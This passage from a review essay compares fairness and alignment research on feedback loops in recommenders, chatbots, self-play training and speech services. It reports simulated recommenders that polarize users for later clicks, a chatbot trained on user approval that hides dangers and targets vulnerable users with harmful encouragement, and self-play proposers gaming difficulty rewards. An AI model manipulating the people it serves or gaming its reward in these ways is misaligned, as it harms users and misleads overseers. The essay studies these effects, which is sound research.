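The simulation's rules make readers more interested in whatever they see, so any recommender will change their interests. Critics can fairly object that this guarantees the result. Krueger and colleagues agree that the shift is built in, but reply that they were comparing training methods under the same rules, and that meta-learning made the shift faster or larger.

This answers the objection that the result is circular, but it doesn't show how much of the extra drift came from the incentive. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tested that more directly by rerunning a slightly modified version of the site with 100 random seeds. They kept PBT but changed the score it used to decide which learners to copy. In one version, a learner's score depended on how well its recommendations would have done if readers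 still had their original interests, so changing those interests could no longer improve its rank.

Interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary PBT, with similar accuracy. This is better evidence that the incentive itself caused part of the drift. However, interests still drifted, and they did so to some extent even when recommendations were random. In this simulated world, the incentive strengthens a loop that would exist without it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if its accidental influence is mostly harmless.

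Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy that rotates learners among copies of the environment so that they don't benefit from their earlier actions. It greatly reduced failures in the two simple tests but did not work on the news site.

### Recommenders that look further ahead

Another objection, made by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, is that small networks trained with PBT don't represent modern recommenders, some of which use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over a longer period. Nobody is trying to hide the value of later clicks from such a system, but it's uncertain whether it will find a way to get them by changing its users.

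They simulated a political feed that recommends 30 posts to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a post of either other kind. Each post from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

Showing this user only left-wing posts would earn about 12 clicks if nothing changed their opinions. Suppose instead that eight right-wing posts were enough to reach the limit. The recommender could show those first and left-wing posts afterwards, for an expected total of

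8 × 0.10 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks

Q-learning found a strategy of this kind for four of the five simulated users, all except the centrist. With left-wing users, it first showed centrist and left-wing posts to identify the type of user. It then showed mostly right-wing posts. Users rarely clicked on these, but the posts made them more partisan, which later increased the algorithm's reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also propose a precise test of whether a learner exploits its influence. It does so if its training leads to a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a setting where recommendations had no effect on preferences. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation, but not on a working platform. The simulated users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's study are much easier to polarise than the people in recent experiments with real feeds, where changes in attitude were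 small.

A separate simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* shows how such influence can distort a recommender's score. One recommender's choices scored 7.49 by the preferences users had at the time, but −0.08 by the preferences they had started with. Another recommender, which was penalized for shifting preferences, scored 5.28 by the later preferences and 6.21 by the original ones. A company that measured only current satisfaction would choose the first recommender, even though its choices had almost no value by users' original preferences.

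Some platforms now deliberately reward their models for users' later behaviour. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest has deployed in several parts of its service for engaging users more deeply within a session and for getting them to adopt uses beyond their established interests. In controlled experiments, these rewards consistently improved measures of engagement and retention.

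In Krueger and colleagues' terms, Pinterest has deliberately rewarded its system for effects that a myopic recommender would ignore. This may be good for users, who may be glad to find a new hobby. But retention figures, like clicks, don't show whether the system discovered an interest or created it.

### Chatbots, users and self-written lessons

Language models can also be rewarded for changing the people who rate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. This experiment isolates the effect of ratings, which OpenAI's account of its flattering GPT-4o update does not.

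In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The incentive therefore ran along the path

advice → what the user does → later ratings

After training, the chatbot left out the dangers, and far more users went ahead with the harmful choice. This is close to Krueger and colleagues' concern, because the chatbot improved its later feedback by changing what its users did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic, since it assumes that choice reliably feels good in the short term.

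In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful habits, and only 2% of the users would reward it for encouraging those habits. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This is a serious failure that an average over all users would hide, but it isn't ADS, because the chatbot exploited an existing difference between users.

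Longer training also seems to make models pay more attention to how they are scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites earlier work in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned more about the grader over the course of one reinforcement-learning run. The paper hypothesizes that such training is the main cause of reward-seeking, because tracking the grader's criteria reliably earns a high score under almost any reward. If that is right, longer training could make models more likely to pursue incentives that earlier versions missed, including incentives to change their data.

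The most direct case in current language-model training is self-play, where a model writes its own exercises. One copy or role, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, trains on them. In the arrangement that *Survive or Collapse* (2026) analyses, the proposer earns more for problems the current solver finds difficult, and a filter decides which ones enter the training data. A common alternative aims for medium difficulty. If the solver succeeds on a share v of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

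1 − 2|v − 0.5|

which is highest when the solver is right half the time. A good exercise at the edge of the solver's ability would earn full marks, but so would a yes-or-no question whose official answer came from a coin toss. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) reports that proposers trained only on this reward frequently produce ill-posed or unsolvable problems.

The damage can spread to the solver, which has to learn from those problems. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), collapse is the default result in self-play if the filter fails or if rewards are no longer tied to correct answers. Here the designers deliberately reward the proposer for changing the training data, but making problems look suitably difficult can be easier than making them useful.

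## Fairness and alignment accounts of the same loops compared

Fairness researchers who study feedback loops ask which groups a system harms, while alignment researchers ask whether training rewards the system for behaving as people intended. Fairness researchers usually look for the cause of harm in the data and in the organisations that collect them. Researchers in both fields have written about the loop in which users leave a service because it works badly for them, so their accounts of it can be compared directly.

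### How a service loses its smaller group

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models the loop as a fairness problem. Developers usually train a speech recogniser to minimise its average error, so speakers with a less common accent have little influence on the result. These speakers get worse service and more of them leave, which makes this a sampling loop in Pagan and colleagues' classification.

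In the model, the expected number of users in group k changes each round as follows:

usersₖ(next) = usersₖ(now) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here Rₖ is the group's average error and bₖ is the number of newcomers. The share of users who stay, ν(Rₖ), falls as the error rises.

Suppose a service must give every user the same number. The right number is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, and each user's error is the squared distance between the number given and the right one. Retraining sets the number to the average of the right numbers for the current users.

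| Larger group's share of users | Error, larger group | Error, smaller group | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.96 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |

As the smaller group shrinks, its error more than triples while the average error falls by almost two-thirds. A company that tracked only the average would think the service was improving.

An equal split treats both groups equally well, but it may not last. Hashimoto and colleagues take the case ν(R) = e^(−R), where 37% of users stay each round at the equal split and newcomers replace the other 63%. Suppose one group happens to grow by 1% and the other shrinks by 1%. The larger group's error falls by about 2%, so its retention rate rises by about 2%, and it keeps about 3% more users than before. Retained users make up 37% of the group, so it ends the round

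0.37 × 3% ≈ 1.1%

above its original size. The lead has grown by a tenth, and it goes on growing until almost all users belong to the larger group.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove a general condition for this. With K groups of equal size and equal error, the balance is unstable if a number that measures how strongly a change in the mix of users affects each group's error is greater than

K(1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R))

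In the example, that number is 4 and the limit is about 3.4. The outcome depends on the retention rule. If people reacted twice as strongly to errors, with ν(R) = e^(−2R), only 14% would stay each round and a 1% lead would shrink to about 0.7%. Newcomers, whom the model adds equally to each group, would then make up most users and keep the groups balanced.

Chance alone can start the process. In one simulation, a classifier began with similar accuracy for two groups, and 1,000 new users from each group joined every round. After 500 rounds, one group had almost no users left.

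### Training for the worst-served users

The remedy that Hashimoto and colleagues propose, distributionally robust optimisation, trains a model for the worst mix of users within some distance of the current one. In practice it minimises the average of

max(ℓ − η, 0)²

where ℓ is the error on one data point and η is a threshold. Errors below the threshold don't count, and large ones count heavily. The method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, which matters because many online services don't ask.

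In the two-number example, a service that minimised the worst group's error would always choose 0. A 1% lead would then shrink to 0.37% in one round. But the average error would be higher, and at a 90% share it would be 1 instead of 0.36.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on software that suggests the next word as people type. They trained it on 366,361 tweets, with the share in African-American English ranging from 10% to 90%. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk each retyped ten tweets using its suggestions and answered a survey, for 1,000 responses in total. For tweets in African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and retention from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for tweets in Standard American English.

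These results are weaker evidence about the loop than about the method, because the researchers simulated the changes over time and measured "retention" by asking workers whether they would use such a system, yes or no. Workers also represented a group only through the tweets they retyped, regardless of their own dialect. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, and warn that it can treat malicious data as a badly served minority.

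*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) shows that common fairness rules can fail to stop the feedback loop, and can even let one group disappear from the user base. A rule helps only if it equalises the factor that makes people leave. For example, equal approval rates might keep loan applicants coming back, but would do little to retain people whose speech the software keeps transcribing wrongly.

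In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) find that when people can choose among several services, they sort themselves across them, and short-sighted retraining produces better outcomes than it does with a single service. But in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) prove that this can fail if people stick to a favourite service at least half the time whatever its quality. A service can then fit its own users perfectly while its error on the whole population is arbitrarily large, even though a model that would serve everyone well exists. They propose that services also train on the answers of competitors' models, which works if a known market leader or most competitors perform well for everyone.

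### The same departures as a gain for the learner

In alignment terms, these departures are a covariate shift that the system itself caused, and they have improved its score. When one group makes up 90% of users, the service's measured average error is 0.36. If the original users had all stayed, half from each group, the same predictions would give an average error of 1.64, compared with 1 at the start.

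Krueger and colleagues ask whether training could favour a recommender for driving readers away. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, each round of retraining fits only the people who remain, so the service benefits from departures, but training does not reward it for causing them.

### Are runaway loops early cases of misaligned incentives?

Some alignment researchers make a stronger claim about recommenders. According to Computing's *Social media*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in his BBC Reith Lectures that a social media algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", meaning the user's mind, to maximise its reward. If he is right, today's loops could be early, small cases of a problem that would become serious with more capable systems.

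For a loop to count as such a case, four things must be true.

| Premise | What it states |
|---|---|
| Influence | The system's outputs change its later data. |
| Gain | That change raises the system's score. |
| Credit | Training favours versions of the system that bring about the gain. |
| Pursuit | The system therefore causes more of the change than it would without the credit. |

Kasirzadeh and Evans describe an instrumental goal using only influence and gain. This section adds credit and pursuit as separate premises because Krueger and colleagues' tests showed that a learner can stand to gain from a shift and still never learn to cause it. The verdicts below come from applying the four premises to the evidence in earlier sections and are not findings of the studies themselves.

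**Patrols.** The patrol urn meets the influence premise because visits determine which crimes enter the record. Whether there is a gain depends on the score. Suppose two areas have equal crime and one gets 90% of the patrols. A forecast that the next discovered crime will be in that area is right 90% of the time, compared with 50% under equal patrols, so concentrating patrols makes the forecast look better. Crimes found per visit would not increase, and the forecast would be less accurate when measured against a victim survey.

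The urn model does not satisfy the credit premise under any of these scores. A discovered crime adds a ball whether or not the last forecast was good, and nothing compares one version of the rule with another. PredPol's published method also only fits past records. A police department could introduce credit by trying different software in different districts and keeping whichever best predicted its own district's records. Testing every candidate on the same old records would not introduce credit, because no candidate influenced those records.

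Lending decisions clearly influence later data. They can also improve some scores, because a lender that tests its model only on accepted borrowers never finds out which refusals were mistakes. Profit is a less misleading score, since refusing a good borrower reduces it. Ordinary retraining doesn't reward the model for either effect, because it fits the model to past borrowers' repayments and ignores what the next model will be unable to learn. There is no evidence that lending models pursue either effect.

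The case is stronger for recommendations. The bedtime-reminder campaign that Luo and colleagues studied gives field evidence of influence. A platform can also gain from changes in its users' habits or in who stays. A recommender trained only on the next click gets no credit for these changes, but one rewarded for bringing people back weeks later does. A recommender may also get credit for them if a company keeps it because it did well in a long trial.

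The only evidence that recommenders try to manipulate users comes from simulations. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reported that a Berkeley study had revealed this behavior, but the users in that study were simulated.

**Language models.** Training on model-written text meets the influence premise, and a collapsing model may score well on its own narrow text while doing worse on human writing. But each model trains on text that already exists, so training doesn't reward it for making its successor's training text easier to predict. Training on user approval can meet all four premises. It did in Williams and colleagues' experiment, in which simulated users asked a chatbot about harmful choices, although the experiment's designers built the gain into the users.

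So most of the loops described in earlier sections are not known cases of misaligned incentives in this strict sense, but they can still be misaligned in a looser one. Baumann, writing about fairness, describes a "fundamental misalignment" between how developers build machine learning systems and the values society expects of them. A patrol forecast that optimises only its fit to biased records is misaligned in Baumann's sense, even though it has no incentive to bias them further.

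### Telling drift from pursuit

A shift is drift if it happens when the learner gets no credit for later effects. To distinguish drift from pursuit, researchers can train two learners in the same environment, one on its immediate score and the other with credit for later effects, and check whether the second produces a larger shift.

The service with two equal groups shows how this would work. A learner scored only on the current round predicts 0, because any other number raises the average error. Predicting a slightly different number, x, adds x² to the error now. By tilting the mix of users, it then saves about 0.54x² in the next round and, if the service simply retrains, another 0.66x² in the round after. A learner with credit for one later round would therefore still predict 0. With credit for two, it would favour one group on purpose, since

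0.54x² + 0.66x² > x²

The environment is the same in each case, and only the credit has changed.

The variance example from performative prediction has the same structure. Repeated retraining settles at 0, while a learner rewarded for making outcomes less variable would move to 0.5. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, the Optimal Oracle shifts a user's interests faster than the Oracle does, but both follow fixed rules, so the simulations cannot show that training would produce this behaviour.

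Krueger and colleagues ran this kind of test on their simulated news site, and the shift grew. Farquhar and colleagues' rerun was cleaner because it removed only the credit for changing readers' interests.

A platform could run the test by dividing its users at random into separate populations. It would train one recommender on next-day engagement and another on engagement over three months, without sharing data between them, then show everyone the same items and survey their interests.

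Whether the shift is drift or pursuit affects which remedy will work. If it is drift, the learner never received credit for later effects, so removing that credit achieves nothing. If it is pursuit, better data may help the learner find more effective ways to change its users.

### What each field counts, measures and repairs

Fairness and alignment researchers seldom engage with each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,536 papers on AI ethics (which includes most fairness research) and AI safety (which includes alignment), and checked 272 of the classifications themselves. About 95.4% of the papers hardly engaged with the other field, and only 59 both engaged with it in depth and combined the concerns of the two. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg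 (2025) found that over 80% of research collaborations stay within one field.

Safety and ethics papers both cover distributional shift. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, safety papers are mostly about whether a shift makes a system perform worse, and ethics papers about whether it makes a system less fair. The two accounts of users leaving compare roughly as follows.

| | Fairness account | Alignment account |
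|---|---|---|
| Harm | A group gets worse service and disappears from the data. | The system scores better by changing its users instead of serving them better. |
| Measurement | Error and retention for each group | Size of the shift with and without credit for later effects |
| Remedy | Wider data collection, protection for the worst-served users, outside audits, and a say for the people affected | A different objective, or a training method that gives no credit for the shift |

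A loop can count as a failure under one account but not the other. A system that drives away an unprofitable minority is unfair, but it does what its designers want if the company is content to lose those people. A recommender that made every group equally extreme could pass a fairness audit while doing something its designers never intended.

Fairness and alignment remedies overlap more than the table shows. Hashimoto and colleagues' method comes from fairness research but works by changing the training objective. To make recommenders better aligned, Vendrov and Nixon suggest letting users state long-term goals in their own words, which also gives the people affected more say. Baumann proposes that users act together to steer a recommender they cannot modify, for example to help new musicians get heard.

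Fairness and alignment researchers already share a formal tool, the causal influence diagram. Everitt and colleagues apply it both to a university that predicts applicants' grades and to a recommender that might manipulate opinions. In the university's diagram, race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school helps to predict grades. The best predictor may therefore respond to race even if it isn't given race as an input, and removing the school from its inputs removes that path. The important arrows for fairness lead into the decision, while those for manipulation lead from the decision through a person's opinions to the score.

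### Objections from fairness research

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, argue that AI safety focuses too much on the developer's control over rewards and training, when real failures usually involve the organisations around a system. They cite the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Managers could review the operators' behaviour but rarely did, and American investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture. Dobbe (2025) returns to this theme in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report.

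Applied to patrols, the objection is that police chose which crimes to count and where to send officers, and that talking about an algorithm's incentives distracts from those choices. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), citing Gebru and Torres, makes the related charge that presenting misaligned AI as a threat to human survival helps developers evade accountability.

Krueger and colleagues do not discuss accountability, but their work suggests a partial reply. As they use the term, an incentive comes from a score and a training method, and people choose both. An auditor who knew this could ask a company who approved a new training method and what they checked. An audit of the data alone might miss the change.

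This reply doesn't address Raji and Dobbe's further point that designers' intentions may be the problem. They note that whoever controls a system can set its priorities, sometimes knowingly against the interests of people with less power. In such cases, aligning the system more closely with its designers would make matters worse.

### Objections from alignment research

Krueger and colleagues argue that a performance metric specifies a goal but not which ways of reaching it are acceptable, so a system can improve its score in ways nobody wanted. They do not apply this argument to fairness metrics, but it holds for those too.

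Suppose a speech recogniser has a 10% error rate on requests from one group. In a second group of 100 people, its error rate is 10% for 80 of them and 50% for the other 20, who have an unfamiliar accent. The second group's average error rate is 18%, so an audit finds a gap between the groups. If the 20 people stop using the system, the average falls to 10% and the audit finds no gap. A company that kept whichever version had the smallest gap after six months would therefore favour versions that drove those people away.

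Fairness researchers have proposed some ways to address the loss of users whom a model serves poorly. Narang and colleagues judge each model on the whole population instead of on its current users, but a company has little data on people who have already left. Hashimoto and colleagues' method gives extra weight to large errors before people leave, but this may not be enough to keep them.

Fairness researchers can also question the evidence for pursuit. Raji and Dobbe want researchers to check safety problems against real cases, and by that standard the evidence is thin because it comes from simulations. An alignment researcher could reply that the lack of field evidence means little until platforms run the comparison. Even if a weak system passed, a stronger one might still fail, since only the more accurate learners in Krueger and colleagues' simulation showed the extra shift.
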